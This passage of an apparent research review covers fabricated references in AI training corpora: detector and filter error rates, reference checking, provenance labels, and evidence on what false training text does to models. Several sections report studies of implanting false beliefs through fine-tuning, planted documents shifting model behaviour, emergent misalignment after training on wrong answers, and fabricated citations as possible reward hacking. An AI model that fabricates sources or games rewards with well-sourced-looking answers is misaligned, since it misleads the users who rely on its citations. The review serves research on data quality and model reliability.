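The result also depends on the assumed rates of 2% and 0.1%, which nobody has measured. If 0.5% of the pages in each group were affected, the filter would catch about 23% of the affected pages by removing 23% of the corpus, which is no better than deleting pages at random.

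Real detectors may do worse than the one in the example. If the filter had the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open version of Pangram on English text, it would remove about 209,000 pages, including about 3,500 of the affected ones. On pages that mix English with another language, false alarms were so common that more than half of the removed pages would be human writing.

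These false alarms tend to cluster on the same sites, which suggests that the detector reacts to page templates as well as writing. They were also more common on the most central sites (12.9% of pages containing English) than on those in the middle of the ranking (9.0%). A filter could therefore delete most of a well-known, human-written course because of its layout.

The commercial detector Pangram 4 raised far fewer false alarms, flagging only 2 of 20,100 older pages. Judging by the overlap between its results and the open version's, it caught about 87% of the AI text in one English benchmark. However, its developer charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues used it only on samples. The open version processed about 30 texts a second. At that speed, a million pages would take about nine hours, and the 1.6 billion pages with enough text in an average crawl would take about 20 months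 without more machines.

Detectors also differ in how often they flag text that a person wrote with AI help. On a set of essays and scientific texts written this way, the open version of Pangram flagged 94% and a second detector, Binoculars, flagged 34%. A developer who removes everything Pangram flags may lose lessons whose authors chose and read every source themselves.

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used detector scores to change how often each text appeared in the training data of two small models, rather than to delete pages. When half of the available text was AI-written, the reweighted mixture produced better models than the human text alone. This suggests that deleting all AI text can remove useful material, but the study measured general performance, not false citations.

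*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole batches of text instead of single pages. It measures the range of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how closely three small language models' predictability scores for each text match. It also calculates how far a batch differs from text known to predate generative AI. This helps a developer choose between large sources, but it can't identify the pages that contain fabricated references. The paper found no loss of accuracy from AI text in a small training test, so it could not show that removing such text helps. Removing a larger share of the text than AI had written risked harming the model.

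### What quality scores measure

Quality classifiers may favour AI-written text over human writing. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5.

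| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, AI-rewritten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average in all 26 subject areas. About 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, rose from 2 or less to the usual passing score of 3.

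The experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers score text higher because AI wrote it or because its style is encyclopedic. Human rewrites in the same style would distinguish these explanations, but the study included none. The difference may not matter much for building a corpus, since a chatbot can produce that style at almost no cost.

Part of the fault lies in the language model's ratings used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

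Two other sources also suggest that quality filters can favour AI-written text. *It's All Training* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 English documents from each of six corpora, and the highest average went to SYNTH, which is entirely AI-generated. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one of its classifiers on 200,000 examples of good text, but a language model had written 190,000 of them, including textbooks and blog posts, so the classifier gives high scores to pages that resemble AI-written textbooks.

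Deliberately faulty text provides the clearest evidence that filters test form and not truth. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected generated code and prose of this kind for *Anti-AI in the Wild* and had three people check a sample. They found defects in 66.5% of the code documents, including broken logic, misused functions and functions that don't exist. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the public pipeline behind the StarCoder2 corpus, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Among the checked documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the pipeline had removed hardly any of the faults.

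A simple test for fabricated packages would not have helped much either. Only 3.0% of the faulty code failed a check for unresolvable imports, compared with 10.0% of the code in The Stack, a widely used corpus.

The results for prose varied more between pipelines. People found defects in 69.6% of the sampled prose documents. The next table shows how much of this prose and of real software documentation each pipeline kept.

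| Pipeline | Faulty generated prose kept | Real technical documentation kept |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's rules kept the faulty prose about 40 times as often as the real documentation. The documentation came from only seven open-source projects, so the rules may keep a larger share of ordinary tutorials. Still, a developer who relies on such rules could lose most of the manuals needed for a technical corpus.

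The classifiers were no better at detecting faults. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the faulty prose a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14), although both were far below the passing score. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the faulty prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

A larger model cannot yet dependably replace human checkers in looking for the faults. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts, while the humans scored 0.92 for agreement with one another.

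They also found one page of machine-generated nonsense in the released FineWeb corpus. They searched a part of it with more than 443 million documents, built from two crawls that had captured 36 known pages of this nonsense. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. One page will not affect a model, but it confirms that such text can pass every stage of a real pipeline, not only a reconstructed one. The test of the code used a reconstruction and assumed that the code had already reached public repositories.

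### Checking references directly

A developer who wants to remove fabricated references, not AI text in general, can extract the references from each page and look them up. Suppose 10% of the million pages in the example have references, ten per page, and every affected page has one fabricated reference. Suppose also that the checker catches 99% of fabricated references and flags 3.7% of real ones, the best rates in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The developer deletes every page with any flagged reference.

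| Method | References to look up | Pages removed | Affected pages removed (of 5,560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete pages that the AI detector flags | 0 | 231,200 | about 4,300 |
| Delete pages with a flagged reference | 1,000,000 | about 35,200 | about 5,500 |
| Delete pages that both methods flag | 231,200 | about 10,200 | about 4,300 |

The reference checker catches more affected pages than the AI detector and removes far fewer pages overall. Running the detector first and checking references only on the pages it flags cuts lookups by more than three quarters. This combination catches nearly as many affected pages as the detector alone but removes less than a twentieth as many pages overall.

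The advantage depends on the false-alarm rate, which is likely to be much higher for teaching material than the 3.7% that Kim and colleagues measured on research references. Even at 3.7%, a page with ten real references has a 31% chance of at least one false flag. If the checker wrongly flagged half of real references, as RefChecker did in one test, it would flag nearly every page with ten. The developer should therefore test the checker on a few hundred pages first. It may be better to delete a page only when a database record contradicts a reference, or when several references on the page are unmatched.

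Checking references is affordable for a selected corpus, but the cost is significant for a whole crawl. Russinovich and colleagues reported a cost of $0.04 per research paper. At that rate, checking the 100,000 pages with references would cost about $4,000, or less if web pages have shorter reference lists. A typical crawl has 1.6 billion text pages, and if 10% of them had references, checking them would cost about $6 million. A developer can reduce this by removing duplicates first and checking each distinct reference once. OpenAlex and Crossref also offer their records for download, so most of the title matching can run locally.

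The checker will miss a fabricated source that appears only in the body text. If it confirms that an entry in a page's reference list is fabricated, the developer should delete both the entry and the claim that cites it, or leave the page out of the training data.

### Excluding retracted works

Crossref distributes the Retraction Watch database for free, so a developer can check the DOIs in a corpus of research papers and books against it and remove retracted works. This takes very little effort and discards almost nothing of value. But it removes very few fabricated references, because publishers have to find a problem before they can retract a work, and journals leave most hallucinated references in the papers they publish.

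The method is even weaker for teaching material. Tutorials and online courses usually have no DOI, and nobody formally retracts them. A retracted book can also stay in a corpus if it appears under another address or if the developer downloaded the list of retractions too early. A list downloaded in June 2025, for example, would not have included *Mastering Machine Learning*, which was already on sale but not yet retracted. Developers should repeat the comparison with an updated list before each training run.

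The developer should keep the retraction notices themselves. A notice that names a fabricated reference and states that the work does not exist is useful training text.

### Provenance labels

A developer can keep doubtful text and record where it came from, who or what wrote it, and when. This provenance record should include at least the page's address, the date of capture and any declaration of AI use. With these details, the developer can remove a source later without rebuilding the whole corpus.

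Some publishers attach signed metadata to their files. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it, together with a statement of origin, using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the statement and whether the file has changed, but not whether the statement is true or the references exist.

A watermark is part of the wording itself. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a favoured and an unfavoured half at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. A detector with the key counts them. Human text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 favoured tokens, and the detector measures how far the actual count *g* departs from that:

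z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are favoured, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of this in unmarked text is less than one in 100 million. If 14 of 20 tokens are favoured, the proportion is the same but the chance is about 6%. A watermark can therefore identify a lesson but not a single reference. It is also weaker in code and in references to real works, where the model has few correct tokens to choose from.

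| Label | What happens when someone copies the words into plain text |
|---|---|
| Signed metadata in or beside the file | Lost |
| A tag in the page's HTML | Lost |
| A visible notice, such as "A language model wrote this lesson" | Kept only if the person copies it too |
| A watermark in the wording | Kept, but weakened by editing, paraphrasing or translation |

Like copying by hand, extracting only a page's main text in a curation pipeline discards the HTML tags and any signed metadata, unless the developer saves them separately first.

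Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, and the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. A separate rule requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform people on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Many programming tutorials would probably fall outside that rule.

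China has required visible labels and metadata labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Neither law requires anyone to check references, and neither adds labels to the unmarked text already in older crawls. A missing label is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the page.

### Training with the source's name attached

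A developer can also put the label in the training text to show where each document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used documents without names, because models trained only on documents with names performed worse on text without them.

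Including web addresses with the text can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's full address reached the same average on nine benchmarks after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that such labels also help if they are detailed enough, but that combining an address with a detailed quality score brings no further gain.

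Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose rules the researchers knew exactly. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage, apparently because the labels had made this unnecessary during training.

These experiments measured learning speed and accuracy, not whether a model trusts one site more than another. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested trust more directly by fine-tuning models on contradictory descriptions of invented chatbots from two named sources. Other training examples had no source and usually agreed with the more reliable of the two. The models learned to repeat the more reliable source's description of each chatbot. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust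 more reliable sources*, also argue that models can learn such preferences from training.

Simply marking a document as unreliable works much less well. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned models on documents with notices before and after the text saying it was fictional. The models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) reports the same effect when researchers attributed the documents to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.

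*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that disclaimers in training documents weakened a model's belief only in egregiously false claims. When asked, the model could recognise from the disclaimers that the documents were false, but it still absorbed their content during training. A fabricated reference is rarely egregiously false, because it looks like a real one. A label such as "references not checked" may therefore have little effect.

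The two sets of results may be compatible. In *Taken out of context*, the models saw many examples that showed which source was right, whereas a disclaimer gives a model no such evidence for discounting a document. The form of the warning may also matter. In informal experiments, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that stating plainly that a document was false did little, but that naming a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert's denial reduced belief significantly. Penman's own remedy leaves the text unchanged and uses a separate module to edit the updates the model receives from each document, so that it learns the content as fiction.

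Models respond more readily to labels in a prompt than to labels in training data. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence without changing the evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions about whether to search further changed in the expected direction. A system that searches a corpus before answering could therefore use provenance labels even if training on them achieves little.

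Without such labels, models take little account of a source's reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how reliable a source was and how far models changed their beliefs after reading its claims. When asked to rate the sources, the models gave ratings that correlated moderately (0.41) with the true ones, so they had some knowledge of reliability but made little use of it. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources.

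## What training on fabricated references does to a model

Nobody seems to have measured what training on fabricated references does to a language model. Searches in late 2026 found no study that trained several models on texts differing only in their share of fabricated references. The evidence below is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from experiments with false facts, few of which came with a citation.

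Suppose a training corpus contains the invented lesson on document search, which cites "Arrows First" by Okonjo and Reyle for the claim that beginners learn fastest by drawing arrows. A model trained on it could change in four ways:

- It repeats the reference when somebody asks for sources on vector search.
- It believes the claim, meaning that it states it as true and relies on it in related tasks, such as planning a lesson.
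- It fabricates more references in general, including on unrelated subjects.
- Its abilities decline, for example in mathematics.

Models can learn false claims from training text, but in the experiments they usually needed far more repetition than a fabricated reference is likely to get. So far, there is little evidence that training on a realistic amount of fabricated references would make a model less capable or more prone to fabricate in general.

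### Repeating a particular reference

A model is more likely to reproduce a reference that appears often in its training data. Niimi found this pattern for real papers, using citation counts as a proxy for frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same pattern for ordinary facts in several languages, and it appeared early in training.

Experiments with invented facts give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can control how often each fact appears. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used this method with models of 360 million parameters. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so appearances of a fact and levelled off at about 1,000. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing out a title, authors and journal, so models may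 need more repetition to learn a full reference.

*FictionalQA* (2025) summarises research indicating that larger models need less repetition. GPT-3 apparently picked up the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" from a handful of documents, so some models need fewer than 300 appearances.

Most fabricated references appear far less often than that, since a model can invent a new one for every request. A corpus like FineWeb could include the lesson up to about nine times a year, once per crawl. "Arrows First" would appear 300 times within a year only if about 33 pages cited it and every crawl captured all of them. A few fabricated references may have spread that widely. The nonexistent paper that Tay asked ChatGPT about already had 43 citations.

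Models also retain facts poorly when they learn them from identical copies. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. The model later answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 correctly when it had learned each fact from varied examples, but only 2.9% when it had learned each from a single repeated statement. People usually copy a reference word for word but restate a claim in their own words, so a model may retain the claim about arrows longer than the names Okonjo and Reyle.

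Naser's results are weak evidence that models usually invent fabricated references afresh instead of recalling them. When Naser ran the same prompts several times, 88.9% of the references that came up repeatedly were accurate, compared with 28.6% of the others. If models had memorised many fabricated references from their training text, those should also have come up repeatedly. Some of the repeated references that were inaccurate may be memorised, but others could be blends of famous papers that the model produces every time.

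### Believing the claim

*Believe It or Not* reports the most thorough tests of whether models believe false training documents. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on one false claim at a time. For each of 24 claims, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, and the team mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

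The trained models could also apply the false claims in other tasks. For example, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F could use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The models kept most of their false beliefs after a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference. Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Only claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were fragile.

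The amount of false text was very large, though. The team tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim, and models typically began to believe a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Few claims supported by a fabricated reference will appear on thousands of pages. The false documents also made up half of the training text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same method and found that using fewer false documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, affected how strongly models believed the claims. In a web corpus, false documents about any one claim make up a far smaller share of the text than in either study.

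On the other hand, the claims in tutorials may be easier to implant than many of those tested. Training implanted a false claim more firmly when the claim was more plausible to the original model. The claim about arrows sounds reasonable, and a model's earlier training data probably contains nothing that contradicts it.

#### Does the reference make the claim more believable?

A citation makes a claim look better supported to a human reader, but it may not have that effect on a model in training. *Believe It or Not* compared several versions of its training documents, including one that attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, one that used believable fictional ones, and one that removed all names and affiliations. All three were equally effective at making models treat the false claims as true. The effect depended on the documents stating the claim directly and agreeing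 with one another.

This suggests that the false sentence causes most of the harm and the fabricated reference adds little. However, the team changed names and affiliations, not formal citations, and did not compare the same claim with and without a reference. Some studies have also found that models can learn during training to rely more on particular sources.

#### Remembering the story but not the details

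A model may keep a false claim after losing the details that came with it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires.

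The false posts made up 1.76% of the training text, or 100 passages in 256,000 tokens. When asked for accounts of the fires, models trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183. Others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133.

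In the same way, a model might advise teachers to draw arrows without naming Okonjo and Reyle. Someone who searched its answers for the fabricated reference would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the lesson had not affected the model.

#### Stating a claim but not using it

Tian and Rizoiu also tested how far a false belief affects a model's decisions. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements per country naming the wrong capital. The models then assigned the wrong capital a higher probability than the correct one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

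The models then played a game in which a fixed program picked a capital based on their yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Direct questions can therefore make a belief seem deeper than it is.

The models in *Believe It or Not* used their false beliefs much more widely. One likely reason is that their training documents were varied, while Tian and Rizoiu's statements followed fixed templates. When the *Believe It or Not* team instead trained models on paraphrases of a single text, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but relied on it less in related tasks. A claim that many tutorials discuss in different ways would probably have a deeper effect than one that many sites copy.

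#### When true and false versions compete

A corpus often contains both the true and the false version of a claim. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on problems that each appeared once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give both answers equal probability. In models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's share ranged from 43% to 55%, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong answers. It fell below half when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn. Training therefore gives the truth little automatic advantage over a consistent error.

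### Warnings and later corrections

*Believe It or Not* put disclaimers on false documents, but these weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. Warnings that identified exactly which parts were false, or that described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", were no more effective.

An instruction to pretend the claim was true did work. The team put it at the start of the training conversations, and the model did not treat the claim as true when tested without it. The team attributes this to the model learning the material as part of a role instead of as a fact. This method would be hard to apply to a web corpus because a developer would first have to know which documents were false.

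None of these tests involved a fabricated reference, and a model might respond differently to an article whose whole subject is that a certain paper does not exist.

There is weak evidence that models also learn little from retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. But they also hardly ever said that a sound article had been retracted, so they may answer "no" by default. The study also doesn't show whether the retraction notices were in the models' training data.

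Correcting a model later only partly works. Tian and Rizoiu continued training some of their models on text that no longer contained the false capitals. The false answers persisted, and in one Qwen study they increased from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts.

Training on the true capitals did restore the correct direct answers. The effect on the game depended on how the false statements had entered the original training text:

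| Original training text | Game accuracy after correction |
|---|---|
| False statements replaced the true ones | 10.8% |
| False statements appeared beside the true ones | 82.7% |
| Only true statements (the control for the first row) | 88.4% |

Random guessing would score 12.5%, so the models in the first row preferred the right capitals when asked directly but could no longer use that knowledge in the game. Correction worked much better in the second row, which is closer to a web corpus, where false claims usually appear alongside true ones. These results come from a few runs of a single model.

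### Fabricating more in general

Training on fabricated references could make a model fabricate more by imitation. If 1% of the references in a corpus were fabricated, a model that matched its training text would fabricate about 1% of its own references through imitation alone. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the fabricated share of references in August 2025 ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. In the largest biomedical test, models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the references they gave from memory. At the rates Zhao and colleagues found, imitation could explain only a small part of this. It could explain more if fabricated references are much more common in tutorials than in research papers, but nobody has measured whether they are.

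Much of the tendency to fabricate references appears after pretraining. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve versions of open models 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the versions came from different stages of training. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%.

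Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models. It slightly reduced fabrication in the three original base models but increased it in a base model added later. Naboulsi suggests that post-training may reward answers that look well sourced, but notes that the models may just be following the instruction to cite.

These results don't rule out an effect of the corpus. A base model could learn from web pages that it is normal to cite works that don't exist, and post-training could then elicit that behavior. Naboulsi did not vary the training text, so the study can't test this.

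In four comparisons of older and newer models, Son and colleagues found that the newer model always exposed users to more fabricated references per answer, and in three of them the increase was several-fold. They suggest that the cause is again post-training, though the trend might look like the result of polluted training data. Developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models may keep citing when the tools are unavailable. They present this explanation as a guess because they did not test it.

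Trends also differ between companies. Naser found that the error rate fell by 33.9% from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next, but rose by 8.0% between generations of Anthropic's. If fabricated references on the web were the main cause, both rates should have risen. But developers filter web data differently, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of fabricated references in the training data.

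False training text can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers (those showing harmful or otherwise concerning behaviour). After fine-tuning on mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time if the errors were mild and over 60% of the time if they were extreme. Its internal activity also shifted towards patterns associated with dishonesty and overconfidence.

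This is the best reason to suspect that fabricated references could have wider effects, but there are three reasons to expect a much smaller change:

- The effect depended on the model disbelieving its training answers. A model has little reason to disbelieve a plausible reference to a paper it has never seen.
- Every answer in the affected training sets was wrong, while a web corpus consists mostly of other text.
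- When the team taught the model a false fact as part of a coherent story, it usually became less misaligned than when it was told to assert the fact. A fabricated reference in an otherwise ordinary lesson resembles the story more than the instruction.

The study did not ask the models for references, so it leaves open whether they would have fabricated more.

Other experiments have shown that small numbers of planted documents can change a model's behaviour.

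### Declining abilities

False facts seem to do little harm to a model's general abilities. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on wrong capitals and, separately, on false statements about the spleen. They then tested it on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in many subjects. Training on wrong capitals lowered its accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but this left it only 0.3 points below the same model given matching training on true statements, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on false statements about the spleen lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, but only 0.2 points more than truthful training did.

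Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the extra training, not from the falsehoods. Without the comparison to training on truthful data, the study would have greatly overstated the harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found little loss of general ability, even in models that gave many misaligned answers.

These results also show that a general exam is a poor test for false beliefs. In another experiment, the same 9-billion-parameter model preferred the wrong capital 99.6% of the time after training on false information. This would hardly affect its score on an exam with few questions about capitals.

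#### The model-collapse argument

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) argues more generally that models will deteriorate as AI-written text replaces human writing in their training data. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted the original text less well. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly repetitive text.

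Repeatedly training models on references generated by earlier models could erase obscure papers from the corpus. Suppose one in every 1,000 references in a corpus is to a certain paper. A model trained on that corpus generates 1,000 references, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of citing the paper, and these become the next corpus. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the paper is missing from the new corpus, and if it is, no later generation can bring it back. After many rounds, only the most-cited works would be left. Models would then have learned fewer real papers on any specialised subject and would guess more often when asked for sources.

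The usual reply is that new text doesn't replace old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding generated data to what was already there. In a simple statistical model, the error after *n* generations is proportional to

- 1 + 1 + 1 + … = *n*, if each generation's data replaces the last
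- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², if the data accumulates

The first sum grows without limit, while the second never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

The web accumulates text more than it replaces it. Old crawls remain available, and about three quarters of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl showed no sign of AI text, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. But accumulation also preserves fabricated references, and the reply concerns average prediction error. A corpus could contain thousands of fabricated references with almost no effect on that average.

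#### Mixing in synthetic text

Recent results on mixing AI-written text into training data are mostly encouraging. The reweighted mixture outperformed human text alone, and Niklaus and colleagues got gains from web pages rewritten as tutorials and in similar formats. Their main tests used models of 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on about 21 billion tokens.

The benefit depends on the kind of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues also tested several existing corpora:

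| Corpus | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages | 13.8 |
| Nemotron-HQ-Synth | Synthetic | 13.5 |
| REWIRE | Synthetic | 13.5 |
| Cosmopedia | Synthetic | 10.3 |
| SYNTH | Synthetic | 10.0 |

Cosmopedia is mostly textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from prompts, so it resembles unchecked AI-written courses more than the rewritten pages do. Its low score may have nothing to do with false content, which the comparison didn't test for.

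These results leave open the question about unchecked citations. A model rewriting a page has the facts in front of it, unlike one writing a reading list from memory. The 12 benchmarks test skills such as reading comprehension, arithmetic and common sense, and none requires the model to give a source. A model could therefore score higher on all of them and still fabricate more references. To find out, somebody would have to compare models trained on two versions of the same synthetic text, one with real references and one with fabricated ones.

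### Learning in training and copying from search

A chatbot can also repeat a fabricated source that it has just found through a web search, even if the source was never in its training data. The two routes can produce the same answer, but they differ in other ways:

| | Learned in training | Copied from search |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes | Usually many appearances in the training text | One page that the search finds |
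| Shortest delay | Months, until a developer releases a new model | As soon as the page is in the search index |
| If the user turns off web search | The error remains | The error disappears |
| If the author deletes the page | The error remains | The error disappears, unless other pages repeat it |

The best-known example of a false source spreading to chatbots involves bixonimania, an eye condition that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it to test whether language models would filter out false information. In early 2024, they published two blog posts and two preprints that blamed the condition on blue light from screens.

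The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The first author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the papers also included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Even so, by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini gave a cause for it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match.

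The timing suggests that the chatbots got the claim mainly through web search, although Osmanovic Thunström, who designed the experiment around Common Crawl, thinks the false papers entered the models' training data. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, but the chatbots were repeating the claim within a few months. Two blog posts and two preprints are also far fewer documents than models needed in the experiments on false beliefs. Neither article describes a test with web search turned off, which would have given a clearer answer. Later models may also have learned the name in training, because there are now many pages about it, including a Wikipedia article. Most of those pages presumably explain that it is a hoax.

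Other researchers then cited one of the fake preprints in a peer-reviewed article that described bixonimania as an emerging condition. This made the preprint look more credible, and a chatbot that searched for the term could now find an apparently independent source.

Fabricated citations can also influence a model when a user includes them in a prompt. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on claims with a real citation, a fabricated citation or none. On average, either kind of citation increased the share of hallucinated answers. Every model did worst when a true claim came with a fabricated citation. Real citations also increased errors about true claims in six of the seven models, so fabrication alone doesn't explain the errors. In some other conditions, fabricated citations made certain models more accurate, perhaps because those models examined the claims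 more carefully.

Models usually hold a false claim less firmly when they read it in a prompt than when they learn it in training. In *Believe It or Not*, models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged, while models trained on it defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap by training models to accept facts from their prompts. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the fact under pressure more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about it.

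### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure all four effects by continuing to train an open base model on otherwise identical texts with different shares of fabricated references. *Layer of Truth* (2025) used a similar design for false facts, varying the false share from 10% to 100%. An experiment on references should include much lower shares to match real collections.

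The base model should have about 30 billion parameters, because very small models already fabricate nearly every reference they write from memory, which leaves little room for the rate to increase. The model should come from a family with a public training corpus, such as OLMo, so that the researchers can check which real works it was trained on.

They would prepare 20 billion tokens of text from before 2023 and insert one million references into it. The versions would differ only in how many of these were fabricated:

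| Share fabricated | Number fabricated | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Shows the effect of the extra training alone |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | The estimated rate on arXiv in August 2025 |
| 2% | 20,000 | The estimated rate on SSRN in August 2025 |
| 10% | 100,000 | A possible rate for careless teaching material |
| 50% | 500,000 | Shows whether any amount has an effect |

In every version, the other references would be real ones of similar length and style. Each fabricated reference would appear once, except in a separate run where some would appear 10, 100 or 1,000 times. That run would also include false claims, some with a fabricated reference and some without, to test whether the reference makes the model more likely to treat the claim as true.

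After training, the researchers would test each model in four ways:

- To see whether it repeats fabricated references, they would ask for sources on the same subjects and search the answers for the inserted titles.
- To see whether it believes the claims, they would ask about them without mentioning a source, and set tasks in which the claims matter.
- To see whether it fabricates more in general, they would ask for references on subjects that the inserted text did not cover, and look up every one.
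- To see whether its abilities have declined, they would use standard benchmarks and compare the results with the 0% version.

Researchers should test each model before and after identical post-training, because post-training has a large effect on fabrication. They should keep web search off throughout.

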